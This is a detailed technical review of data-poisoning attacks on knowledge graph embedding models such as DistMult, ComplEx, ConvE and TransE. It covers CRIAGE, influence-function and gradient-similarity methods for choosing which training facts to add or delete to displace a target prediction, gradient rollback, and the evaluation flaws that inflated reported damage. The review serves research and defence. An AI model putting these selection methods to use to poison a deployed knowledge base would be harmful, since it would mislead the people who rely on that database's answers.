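Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimates against actual retraining on two small graphs, Nations (14 entities and 1,592 training triples) and Kinship (104 entities and 4,006 training triples). For each of 10 random targets, they removed each neighbouring triple in turn, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the target's score. For additions, they did the same with 200 random triples that shared the target's object. All vectors had 10 dimensions.

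They then ranked the candidates by actual effect and compared that ranking with the rankings from several estimates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Nations, adding | Nations, removing | Kinship, adding | Kinship, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score for the candidate | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
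| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

CRIAGE comes close to the full influence function with far fewer computing resources. The full version ran out of memory above 10 dimensions, so the test used short vectors. The high figures for removal suggest that the sign error did little harm here, either because the code has the correct sign or because c was small.

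The deletion formula of Zhang and colleagues gives extra benefit to triples that the model scores highly, but in this test a triple's score barely predicted its influence (first row). Their formula also has no Hessian, and without the Hessian the influence function lost most of its accuracy on Nations, though much less on Kinship.

Lawrence and colleagues object that Pezeshkpour and colleagues, when retraining, either started from pretrained models or used non-standard strategies and settings to ensure that training converged. This matters because the Taylor expansion assumes that the new optimum lies close to the old one. A model that starts from its old vectors will probably end up nearby, but one that starts from random vectors may not. An attacker usually cannot choose how the victim retrains, so the correlations may be better than those an attacker would get.

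The test also measures agreement over the whole list of candidates, although an attacker uses only the top one. It doesn't evaluate the decoder, because CRIAGE scored all the candidates by brute force.

### The damage

For the attack itself, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained DistMult and ConvE on YAGO3-10 and WN18, added false triples and retrained. They tried three versions of CRIAGE:

- CRIAGE-Add lowers the target's own score.
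- CRIAGE-FT instead raises the score of a false triple, the one the model ranks just below the target.
- CRIAGE-Best uses whichever of these has the larger estimated effect on its triple's score.

As a control, they added random false triples with the target's object. They ran everything on two sets of targets, the full test set of 5,000 triples and a set of 100 triples that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins. The table gives Hits@1 in percent.

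| Graph and model | Targets | No attack | Random | CRIAGE-Add | CRIAGE-FT | CRIAGE-Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10, DistMult | all | 37.0 | 34.9 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 26.9 |
| YAGO3-10, ConvE | all | 41.2 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| WN18, DistMult | all | 93.1 | 91.1 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| WN18, ConvE | all | 93.3 | 90.1 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| YAGO3-10, DistMult | 100 least certain | 100 | 87.6 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
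| YAGO3-10, ConvE | 100 least certain | 100 | 83.0 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 54.8 |
| WN18, DistMult | 100 least certain | 100 | 90.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| WN18, ConvE | 100 least certain | 100 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 79.5 | 78.4 |

According to the paper's introduction, the attack lowers Hits@1 by up to 50.7% on YAGO3-10 and 27.3% on WN18. Both figures are for CRIAGE-Best attacks on DistMult, using only the least certain targets. Over the full test sets, the same attack lowers Hits@1 by 10.1 points on YAGO3-10 and 15.2 on WN18.

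The least certain targets are the easiest to push out of first place, since a slight drop in score is enough. On these targets in YAGO3-10, DistMult loses 12.4 points even when the added triples are random, so choosing the triples well accounts for about 38 of the 50.7 points it loses to the attack. Over all targets in that graph, choosing them well accounts for 8 of the 10.1 points lost.

Most of the targets that lost first place probably did not fall far. After the attack on the least certain YAGO3-10 targets, DistMult's MRR was 0.658. The targets still in first place contribute 0.493 of that, so the others have an average reciprocal rank of about 0.33, which corresponds to third place. A user who reads only the top answer would be misled about half the time, but many of the correct answers would still be in the top ten.

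Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude from the full test sets that the YAGO3-10 models are more robust than the WN18 models. The YAGO3-10 models did lose fewer points, but DistMult started with only 37 there. It lost 27% of its correct first-place rankings on YAGO3-10, compared with 16% on WN18, and ConvE shows the same pattern. Performance on the least certain targets also fell more on YAGO3-10. These results suggest that the WN18 models are more robust, perhaps because most WN18 test triples have their reverse in the training data, and an added triple leaves that evidence in place.

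CRIAGE-FT does more damage than CRIAGE-Add in every row. The researchers explain that a false triple has no existing evidence behind it, so its score is easier to change. Lowering the target's score is also an indirect way to lower its rank, because the competing triples can share a vector with the target. When the query is (?, works_with, Joe), they all contain Joe's vector, so changing that vector changes their scores as well as the target's.

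One false triple per target amounts to 5,000 for a full test set, presumably all added before a single retraining. That is 0.5% of the training set in YAGO3-10 and 3.5% in WN18. Some of the overall drop in performance may therefore come from edits that affect targets other than their own.

### What the false triples look like

For the target (Quincy Promes, wasBornIn, Amsterdam), CRIAGE-Add selected a false fact to add to DistMult's training data: that Amsterdam is the gender of Gmina Krzeszyce, a district in Poland. For (Jalna District, isLocatedIn, India), it selected (United States, hasWonPrize, India). Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that most of the attacks are attempts to change the object's type by linking it to a subject and relation that fit a different kind of entity.

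Such triples may be effective, but they are easy to detect. A database that accepts only genders as objects of hasGender would reject the first one. CRIAGE has no term for plausibility, and the 2019 experiments did not include such a filter.

The estimate might also help a defender. The researchers added one random false triple to the neighbourhood of each of 100 known facts and retrained DistMult. They then used the estimate to find the neighbour whose removal would lower the known fact's score least, and marked that neighbour as false. They found the error 42% of the time when both the subject and the relation were random, and 55% when only the subject was. Picking a neighbour at random worked 19.7% of the time. However, they knew each neighbourhood contained exactly one error, and they did not test triples that an attacker had chosen.

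### Limits and the attacker's assumptions

The same-object rule limits the experiments more than the mathematics. An appendix derives similar estimates for edits that share the target's subject or both of its entities, and another for TransE, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not test any of these estimates.

The formula also depends on the loss. Lawrence and colleagues list as a drawback that CRIAGE works only with a sigmoid, not a softmax. A softmax gives the same gradient and steepness for the object's vector if p is the softmax probability, so an adapted version seems possible. It would still ignore the rival objects, whose vectors a softmax also pushes away.

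A more practical problem is that H may have no inverse. With all other vectors fixed, H is a sum of terms of the form p(1 − p)wwᵀ, plus any regularisation. If the model is very confident about most triples, their terms are close to zero, and the rest may not span every direction. The paper states that H is invertible in practice. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues used the code published by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, they got a "singular matrix" error for ConvE and could not report results for it. They note that different training settings for the victim model might fix this, but that there is no systematic way to find them. An attacker would not normally control those settings anyway. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of H would make it invertible, but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

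CRIAGE's running time depends on how many facts share the target's object. On Kinship, the time to find an edit hardly changed as the number of entities grew, but Lawrence and colleagues report that it took three hours to explain a prediction on MovieLens, a graph of film ratings.

CRIAGE is a white-box attack that requires more knowledge than the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Besides the model's scoring function and trained vectors, the attacker must know the loss and enough of the training data to compute H. For additions, the attacker must also train the decoder separately for each model and graph. As before, the attacker must know the target in advance.

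In return, the attacker needs only one edit per target and doesn't have to change any facts about the subject. Karl could leave his own record unchanged and add one false triple about Joe or, with CRIAGE-FT, about whoever the model ranks second.

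## Gradient similarity and influence functions as attacks: Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021

CRIAGE's formula is a special case of instance attribution, a family of methods that estimate, without retraining, which training examples a neural network's prediction depends on. Researchers had used these methods mainly to explain the predictions of image and text models until Bhardwaj and colleagues used them to attack KGE models. The attacker finds the training triple that contributed most to the target's prediction and deletes it.

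The study compares seven influence scores φ(z, x), where z is the target triple and x is a training triple in its neighbourhood. Three compare the triples' feature vectors and three compare their gradients. The seventh is the influence function, which also accounts for the curvature of the loss.

### Comparing feature vectors

A KGE model has a vector for each entity and relation, but only a single number for each triple. To get a vector for a triple, Bhardwaj and colleagues left out the last step of the scoring function, which adds up the elements. In DistMult, the feature vector f is s∘r∘o, the element-by-element product of the three vectors. In ComplEx it is the real part of s∘r∘ō, and in TransE it is −(s + r − o). In ConvE it is the neural network's output multiplied element by element with o.

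The attacker can then measure how similar two triples are in three ways:

- Dot product: f(z)·f(x)
- Euclidean: −‖f(z) − f(x)‖
- Cosine: f(z)·f(x) / (‖f(z)‖ ‖f(x)‖)

If the model represents two triples in a similar way, the training triple may have shaped the prediction for the target.

The three measures can rank the same triples differently. In the earlier DistMult example, the target has s = (1, 2) and r∘o = (2, 0.5), so its feature vector is (2, 1). The attacker can delete one of two triples with the same subject, C or D.

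| Triple | Feature vector | Dot product | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | −1.12 | 1.00 |
| D | (3, −1) | 5.0 | −2.24 | 0.71 |

The dot product selects D, while the other two measures select C. C points in exactly the same direction as the target, but D's vector is almost three times as long, and the dot product increases with a vector's length as well as its alignment with the target.

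In DistMult, a triple (s, r, o) and its reverse (o, r, s) have identical feature vectors and identical scores. If the target's reverse is in the training graph, it therefore has the highest possible cosine and Euclidean similarity to the target, and the attacker deletes it. Under the dot product, another triple with a longer vector may still rank higher. ComplEx behaves the same way if the relation's vector has no imaginary part, which is how the model represents a symmetric relation. ConvE does not, because its network processes the subject but not the object.

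### Comparing gradients

The next three scores apply the same measures to gradients. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss for the target with respect to all the model's parameters, and g(x) the gradient for the training triple. One step of gradient descent on x changes the parameters by −ηg(x), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the target's loss by

−η g(z)·g(x)

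If the dot product is large and positive, training on x also helps the model predict z, so x is a good triple to delete. The Euclidean version replaces the dot product with −‖g(z) − g(x)‖, and the cosine version uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

The direct attack of Zhang and colleagues also reduces to a dot product of gradients in models such as DistMult, but it uses the gradient of the score with respect to a single entity's vector. The 2021 version uses the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter, so it also reflects how well the model already fits each triple. It requires more computation because the attacker has to compute a separate gradient for each neighbour.

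### Influence functions

A triple's gradient shows only the direction in which the triple pushes the parameters. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how far the parameters would move if the triple were removed from the training data.

1. At the end of training, the gradients of all n training triples add up to zero.

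2. Removing x takes g(x) out of the sum, so the remaining gradients no longer balance.

3. A first-order Taylor expansion gives the shift that restores the balance, approximately (1/n)H⁻¹g(x), where H is the Hessian of the average loss over all parameters.

4. The target's loss changes by g(z) times that shift. Since n is the same for every candidate, the attacker can ignore it and use

φ(z, x) = g(z)·H⁻¹g(x)

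Without the Hessian H, the influence function is the gradient dot product. The Hessian matters when the loss constrains some parameters much more tightly than others. Suppose a model has two parameters, with g(z) = (1, 1), and the attacker is choosing between triple E, with gradient (2, 0), and triple F, with gradient (0, 1). The gradient dot product is 2 for E and 1 for F. If H has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the second parameter is much easier to move. The influence function is then 0.5 for E and 2 for F, so the attacker would choose F instead of E.

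For DistMult on FB15k-237, H would take up some 35 terabytes. Bhardwaj and colleagues never computed it. For each target they estimated the vector H⁻¹g(z) once, then took its dot product with the gradient of each neighbour. Their estimator, LiSSA, relies on the series

H⁻¹g = g + (I − H)g + (I − H)²g + …

and computes each term from a sample of the training data. With H = 0.5 and g = 1, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches the correct value of 2. It converges only if the eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and 2, so the settings need care. KGE models also have non-convex losses, for which H may have no inverse or may have negative eigenvalues. Bhardwaj and colleagues dealt with this by adding a damping term to H.

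The estimate takes about one pass through the training data for each target. The table gives the time in seconds to select deletions for 100 targets against DistMult.

| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| CRIAGE | 2.2 | 75 |
| Features, Euclidean | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Features, cosine | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Gradients, cosine | 9.5 | 141 |
| Influence function | 4,752 | 4,750 |

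According to Bhardwaj, the influence function took nearly five hours for ConvE on FB15k-237.

### Turning a deletion into an addition

All seven scores rank triples that already exist, so they cannot directly rank the millions of false triples an attacker could add. To choose an addition, Bhardwaj and colleagues start from the triple they would have deleted. They keep its relation and the entity it shares with the target, and replace the other entity with the one whose vector is least similar to its own. They measure similarity by cosine in multiplicative models and by Euclidean distance in TransE.

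If the most influential triple is (Karl, deposits, Acc), the attacker adds (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean), where Acc_clean is the entity least similar to Acc. The attacker searches only the entities (about 14,500 in FB15k-237) instead of every combination of entity and relation.

In DistMult, training on (Karl, deposits, Acc) pulls Karl's vector in the direction of r∘o. If the new object's vector were −o, the false triple would pull Karl's vector in the opposite direction and weaken the influence of the true one. But training can also fit the false triple by moving the new object's vector, especially if that entity has few other facts, and Karl's vector may then hardly change. The rule also ignores entity types, so the entity least similar to an account may well be a country or a person, which would make the false triple easy to spot.

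### The common test

Earlier papers differed in the graphs, models and neighbourhoods they used. Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed every method one edit per target, chosen from the same candidates: all the training triples that contain either entity in the target triple. They attacked DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on WN18RR and FB15k-237.

For each model and graph, they drew 100 targets at random from the test triples that the model ranked first. TransE ranked only 15 test triples first on WN18RR, so they used all 15. They applied the edits for all the targets together and retrained the model once.

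The table shows the MRR of the WN18RR targets after deletions, starting from 1.00.

| Deletion chosen by | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, anywhere | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Random, neighbourhood | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Direct attack | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | – | error | – |
| Features, dot product | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
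| Features, Euclidean | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Features, cosine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Gradients, Euclidean | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

A single well-chosen deletion per target cuts the MRR to 0.25 for DistMult, 0.28 for ComplEx and 0.17 for ConvE. For TransE the lowest figure is 0.54, from the direct attack of 2019. With only 15 targets, one target falling from first place to a very low rank lowers the MRR by 0.07, so the gap between 0.54 and the cosine score's 0.56 is too small to be meaningful. Gradient rollback, the explanation method of Lawrence and colleagues, did about as well as random deletion in this test.

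Reversed triples probably explain much of the pattern. WN18RR has no pairs of inverse relations, but it has symmetric relations, which run both ways under the same name. For example, derivationally_related_form links words such as "break" and "breakable". For each of the seven scores, Bhardwaj gives an example of a ComplEx target whose rank fell furthest, and the deleted triple was always the target's own reverse. There are only five different targets, because three of the scores share the one that links the noun "departed" to the verb "snuff it".

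On DistMult, where a triple and its reverse have identical feature vectors, the cosine and Euclidean scores give the same result, 0.25. The dot product, which can score longer vectors higher, does no better than a random neighbour. On ConvE, the cosine and Euclidean scores also fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to the depth of ConvE's network, since the feature vectors come from its output and not directly from the embeddings. ConvE also treats subject and object differently, which could have the same effect because a triple's feature vector no longer matches that of its reverse.

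The gradient scores work on ConvE, perhaps because of how Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it. They turned each triple (s, r, o) into two queries, predicting o from (s, r) and s from (o, r), with the same relation vector in both. The reverse triple (o, r, s) produces the same two queries, so its gradient should closely match the target's.

### Why the 2019 attacks did worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the direct attack suits additive models because it measures influence as a difference between two scores. The algebra offers another explanation for its failure on DistMult and ComplEx. In those models the attack amounts to a dot product of unnormalised gradients, so a neighbour with large vectors can outrank the target's reverse. Its results on the two models, 0.88 and 0.86, are almost the same as those of the feature dot product, 0.89 and 0.85. The gradient dot product isn't normalised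 either, but it covers all the parameters. The reverse triple shares both entities and the relation with the target, while most neighbours share only one entity, which probably gives the reverse enough of an advantage to outrank them.

CRIAGE does better than random deletion on DistMult, but much worse than most of the new scores. Its formula assumes binary cross-entropy, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their models with cross-entropy over a softmax. They therefore repeated the WN18RR test on a DistMult model trained with binary cross-entropy. CRIAGE lowered the MRR to 0.67, a little further than before, but the cosine score lowered it to 0.12, so the mismatch in the loss doesn't explain the gap.

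### Why the Hessian added little

The influence function scored within 0.03 of the gradient dot product in all eight deletion tests, but took over 40 times as long on FB15k-237 and over 600 times as long on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need the inverse Hessian.

This can be reconciled with the experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues on the small Nations graph, where leaving out the Hessian cut the correlation with actual retraining from 0.99 to about 0.1. That experiment measured the ranking of all the candidates, but an attacker needs only the best one. If one triple stands out, as a reversed triple does, the attacker will find it even with a crude score.

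Damping may also have made the estimate less accurate than the exact influence function. It replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the inverse approaches I/λ, and the ranking approaches that of the gradient dot product. Like CRIAGE, the method assumes that retraining ends close to the old parameters.

### How much of the damage on FB15k-237 comes from the attack

On FB15k-237, the attacks appear to lower the MRR by about 40%, but so do random deletions in several cases.

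| Deletion chosen by | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, anywhere | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Random, neighbourhood | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Direct attack | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| CRIAGE | 0.62 | – | error | – |
| Features, dot product | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Features, Euclidean | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Features, cosine | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
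| Gradients, dot product | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gradients, Euclidean | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Influence function | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The best attack on DistMult lowers MRR by 0.44, to 0.56. Deleting one random triple per target from anywhere in the graph lowers it by 0.32, so the choice of triple accounts for at most 0.12 of the drop.

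Some loss is inevitable because the targets were all triples that the model ranked first. DistMult ranked only 1,183 of the 20,438 test triples first, or about 6%, compared with 38% on WN18RR. Suppose a target leads its nearest rival by only 0.1, and retraining typically shifts the gap by 0.3 in either direction. The target will often lose first place even if the graph has not changed. Other triples that narrowly missed first place will move up, but they are not in the sample. Since every target starts at 1.00, the average can only stay the same or fall.

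Retraining does change many individual predictions. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven types of KGE model five times each with different random seeds. DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 varied little between runs (standard deviation 0.002), but for most combinations of model and graph, roughly 40% of the top-ranked answers differed from one run to the next. Changing only the type of graphics card had an effect of similar size. TransE was more stable, keeping at least 80% of its top answers, and it also has the highest random baseline in the table above.

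Their 40% figure covers all test queries, including those the model answers wrongly. Correct answers that the model ranks first are probably more stable, so retraining alone may not explain a fall from 1.00 to 0.68.

Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt found another cause in the evaluation itself (*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, 2022). In the filtered evaluation, other known correct answers do not count against the target. Before the attack, Bhardwaj and colleagues filtered out all known facts. Afterwards, their filter left out the deleted triples and all test triples except the targets. If the test set also contained (Karl, works_with, Alice), Alice would not count as Joe's rival before the attack but would count afterwards. Joe could then drop to second place without any change in the model.

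Betz and colleagues measured the effect by applying both filters to the same ComplEx model on FB15k-237, without retraining it. Changing the filter alone lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.756. With the attack and retraining as well, it fell to 0.619, so almost two thirds of the apparent damage came from the change of filter. The effect should be greatest where queries have many correct answers, as they often do in FB15k-237.

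Betz and colleagues then kept the filter fixed and repeated the deletion tests five times on three of the models. As a control, they also retrained the model on the unchanged graph. The "best attack" row gives the lowest MRR among the scores they re-tested from the 2021 paper. They did not re-test the influence function.

| Average MRR over five runs | ComplEx | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
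| WN18RR, retraining only | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| WN18RR, random neighbour | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| WN18RR, best attack | 0.272 | 0.237 | 0.174 |
| FB15k-237, retraining only | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.821 |
| FB15k-237, random neighbour | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.818 |
| FB15k-237, best attack | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.777 |

The effects on WN18RR are still large. On FB15k-237, retraining alone causes a drop of about 0.135 for DistMult, less than half the 0.32 drop that random deletions appeared to cause in 2021. The best attack adds only another 0.05. About 80% of DistMult's targets still rank first after plain retraining, compared with 73% after the most effective attack.

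The drop beyond a random control is therefore a much fairer measure than the total drop. It removes the losses that any retraining would cause, along with most of the distortion from the filter. But it doesn't fully correct the 2021 figures. If the attacker deletes another correct answer to the target's own query, the filter no longer excludes that answer, so it competes with the target in the ranking again. A random deletion elsewhere in the graph rarely has this effect. This may help explain why the best attack's advantage over random deletion on DistMult was 0.12 in the original test but only about 0.05 in the corrected one.

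### Why sparse graphs are easier to attack

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference between the two graphs to density. A WN18RR target has few neighbours, so its prediction may depend on one or two of them. In FB15k-237, a prediction probably depends on a group of triples, and deleting one leaves the others in place. In their ComplEx experiments, the largest fall in rank was almost 40,000 places on WN18RR, nearly the full length of the ranking, and about 150 places on FB15k-237.

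Individual cases support this. One FB15k-237 target named J. K. Rowling as the author of the story behind *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*. The attack based on the cosine score deleted the same fact about *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. This was a sensible choice, but the target's rank did not change. The two films are still connected by their shared cast, genres and award nominations. Betz and colleagues describe a similar case, the Japanese nationality of the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro. Her birthplace, her residence in Tokyo and a triple that describes her as a Japanese voice actor each support the prediction.

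Density is only part of the explanation, because the kind of evidence also matters. Betz and colleagues found that many WN18RR targets follow directly from their reverse triple. Target selection favours such cases, since a model can easily rank a triple first if it has seen the same fact in reverse. WN18RR may therefore look more fragile in this test than it would with targets that had no reverse triple.

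Even there, deleting the reverse sometimes has no effect. One target, which linked a sense of "love" to a sense of "passion", kept its rank after the attack removed the reverse. WordNet lists several senses of each word as separate entities and links them to one another, so plenty of evidence for the target remained.

Bhardwaj also suspects that some FB15k-237 triples are too incoherent for attribution to work well. Freebase used intermediate nodes for facts involving more than two entities, such as a film, a crew member and that person's job. FB15k's creators removed these nodes and joined the relations on either side. One resulting triple links the film *The Reader* directly to the job "Sound Mixer", and it is hard to say which other triple should explain it.

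### Additions do much less

The next table compares the best of the seven new methods for additions with random additions, using the original filter.

| Graph and addition | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, random neighbourhood | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| WN18RR, best new method | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237, random neighbourhood | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
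| FB15k-237, best new method | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

On WN18RR, a chosen addition lowers the scores of the three multiplicative models by about 0.1, a fraction of the drop from a deletion. The true evidence for the target stays in the graph, and one contrary triple does little to outweigh it. On FB15k-237, chosen additions do better than random ones by 0.03 to 0.06, and the changed filter makes that difference uncertain.

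The 2019 methods, CRIAGE and the direct attack, did no better. On DistMult, both left the MRR at 0.98 on WN18RR, close to the random result. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the direct attack's poor performance to its random sampling of candidates. However, when they tried samples of 5% and 20% of all possible additions, the results for the multiplicative models differed by no more than 0.02. A larger sample might still help.

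TransE on WN18RR is the exception, since none of the new methods beat a random addition in the neighbourhood. Most of its 15 targets involve hierarchical relations such as has_part, and for 13 of them the most influential triple under the cosine score has the same relation as the target. Deleting that triple breaks a link in the hierarchy. The addition rule keeps the relation and changes only an entity, so it adds another link of the same kind. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this preserves the hierarchy that TransE uses to score the target.

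### What the attacker needs

All seven methods are white-box attacks, but they require different levels of access. To compare feature vectors, the attacker needs the trained embeddings, the scoring function and the target's neighbours, plus the network weights for ConvE. Gradient scores also require the loss function, and the influence function further requires enough of the training data to estimate the Hessian. The extra access barely improved the attacks on DistMult and ComplEx, but against ConvE on WN18RR, only the scores that used the loss worked well.

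## Gradient rollback as explanation and as attack

The influence scores in the 2021 test are all computed from a finished model, whereas gradient rollback, which Lawrence and colleagues published a year earlier, uses a record of the training. Each time a triple changes the model's vectors, the training code adds the change to a running total for that triple. To estimate the triple's influence on a prediction, the user subtracts its total from the target's vectors and recomputes the prediction's score.

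Lawrence and colleagues wanted to explain predictions. *Understanding Gradient Rollback*, a short account from their laboratory, NEC Laboratories Europe, describes a model that predicts that China has an embassy in Egypt. Gradient rollback traces this prediction to the recorded fact that China has treaties with Egypt. The laboratory also uses such models to suggest drug pairs to test for interactions, and explanations help researchers decide which suggestions deserve an experiment.

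### Why an explanation can serve as an attack

Lonardi and colleagues define a "necessary" explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, most worsens the prediction's rank. An attacker who deletes triples is looking for the same set. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that one of their tests also measures how well gradient rollback finds triples for "effective removal attacks", and warned that an adversary might use the method to find a model's weaknesses.

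Explanation and attack can call for different facts when the evidence is redundant. Suppose the graph also records that China and Egypt exchange ambassadors, and either this fact or the earlier one is enough for the prediction. Deleting only one would not change the prediction, so neither is a useful target for an attack that deletes a single fact. Someone who asks why the model made the prediction would still want to know about both. A method that fails as an attack may therefore still produce explanations that people find sensible, but it fails the test Lawrence and colleagues chose for it, which is to remove the facts it identifies and retrain the model.

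### The record and the rollback

Every training triple x starts with a total γ(x) of zero. The total has three parts, one for each of the triple's vectors. Whenever the model trains on x, the code updates it:

γ(x) ← γ(x) − α∇L(x)

Here α is the learning rate and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the triple's loss at that moment, so the added term is exactly the step that plain gradient descent takes. After training, the influence of x on a target z is

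φ(z, x) = f(z; θ) − f(z; θ − γ(x))

where θ stands for the trained parameters and f for the score, or for the probability that the model derives from it.

The target's score depends on only three vectors, and γ(x) covers only the three vectors of x. If x and the target share no entity or relation, subtracting γ(x) leaves the score unchanged and the estimate is zero. The user therefore has to check only the triples that share an element with the target. On FB15k-237 that means about 5,500 score computations per prediction, which took Lawrence and colleagues six minutes on average. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who considered only triples that share an entity, needed about three minutes for 100 targets.

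The record contains 3 × h × n numbers, where h is the dimension of the vectors and n is the number of training triples. For FB15k-237 with 100 dimensions, this is 82 million numbers, or about 330 megabytes. Lawrence and colleagues describe the record as about the same size as the model, but the model has only about 1.5 million numbers on that graph, so the record is about 55 times larger. On WN18RR, which has fewer triples per entity, the record would be about six times larger than the model. Storage is not an obstacle for either graph, but it could become one for a full-sized knowledge graph, since every hundred million triples would need 240 gigabytes at 200 dimensions.

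The record omits two kinds of change. The first is to the vectors of the false answers in the corrupted triples, of which there were 500 per training step in the FB15k-237 experiments. If Joe is among the false answers while the model trains on (Karl, works_with, Alice), the step pushes Joe's vector away from Karl's query, but the total recorded for that triple leaves out this change. Lawrence and colleagues argue that this part of the loss is roughly the same for all triples and can be ignored. The second kind is to ConvE's shared filters and projection weights, and including these changes would make the record far larger.

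### Why the estimate can be too large

Suppose a DistMult model has one-dimensional embeddings. The target triple's subject and relation embeddings multiply to 2, and its object's final embedding is 1.5, so its score is 3. Over all of training, triple A, which shares only the object with the target, contributed 0.6 to the object's embedding. Rolling A back leaves 0.9 and lowers the score to 1.8, so A's estimated influence is 1.2.

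If the attacker actually deletes A and the victim retrains, the object's embedding is unlikely to end at 0.9. The other triples that share the object would fit badly there, so training on them would move the embedding for longer. If this brings it back to 1.3, the score is 2.6 and the true influence is 0.4, a third of the estimate.

If every estimate were three times too large, an attacker could still use them, because the order of the triples would stay the same. But the error varies, because some triples are easier to replace than others. Suppose triple B contributed 0.4 to the same embedding and no other triple pulls in quite the same direction, so that retraining without B ends at 1.15.

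| Deleted triple | Recorded contribution | Estimated influence | Embedding after retraining | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.7 |

Gradient rollback selects A, although deleting B would do almost twice the damage. CRIAGE and influence functions use the Hessian to estimate this response of the other triples, but gradient rollback has no term for it.

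Longer training widens the gap between a triple's estimated and true influence. After the embeddings have settled, triples still produce updates to them, but these updates cancel out. For example, if two triples move an embedding by 0.01 in opposite directions on each pass through the data, 100 more passes add 1.0 to the recorded total for each triple, even though the embedding and each triple's true influence have not changed. Lowering the learning rate during training slows this growth but does not stop it.

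### What the theorem guarantees

Lawrence and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two training runs that start from the same vectors, one on all n triples and one without triple x. The function f can be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the target's probability, that meets two conditions: L limits how fast f changes as the parameters move, and β limits how fast its gradient changes. The learning rate at step t is at most c/t. If x and the target share an element, then after T steps the expected difference between gradient rollback's estimate of f and the value in the retrained model is less than

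Λ = (1 + 1/(βc)) / (n − 1) · (cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1))

This Λ comes from work by Hardt, Recht and Singer on the stability of gradient descent. It is an upper bound on how much removing one triple can change f.

Λ also bounds the error of a method that skips the rollback and always answers "no influence", because that error is the change that retraining causes. Under the theorem, gradient rollback's only advantage is that its error is strictly less than Λ, while the other method's error is at most Λ.

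The proof indicates that this advantage can be small. The two runs drift apart because x pushes the vectors in only one of them, and because the other triples then act on slightly different vectors. Subtracting γ(x) removes the direct pushes but leaves the second effect, which brought the embedding back to 1.3 in the example. The second effect usually accounts for most of the bound. With one pass over FB15k-237 and the illustrative values βc = 1 and cL² = 1, Λ is about 0.004, and following the steps of the proof for gradient rollback lowers it by less than 1%.

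The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the method ranks triples in the right order. Suppose the bound is 0.4, and two triples have true influences of 0.3 and 0.1. Respective estimates of 0.0 and 0.4 are within the bound but reverse the order. Estimating zero for every triple would also satisfy the bound. Gradient rollback may rank triples well in practice, but that has to be shown by experiments.

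Those experiments did not quite match the theorem's conditions either. Lawrence and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that moves each vector according to a running average of recent gradients. The change that the code records for one triple therefore comes partly from earlier triples.

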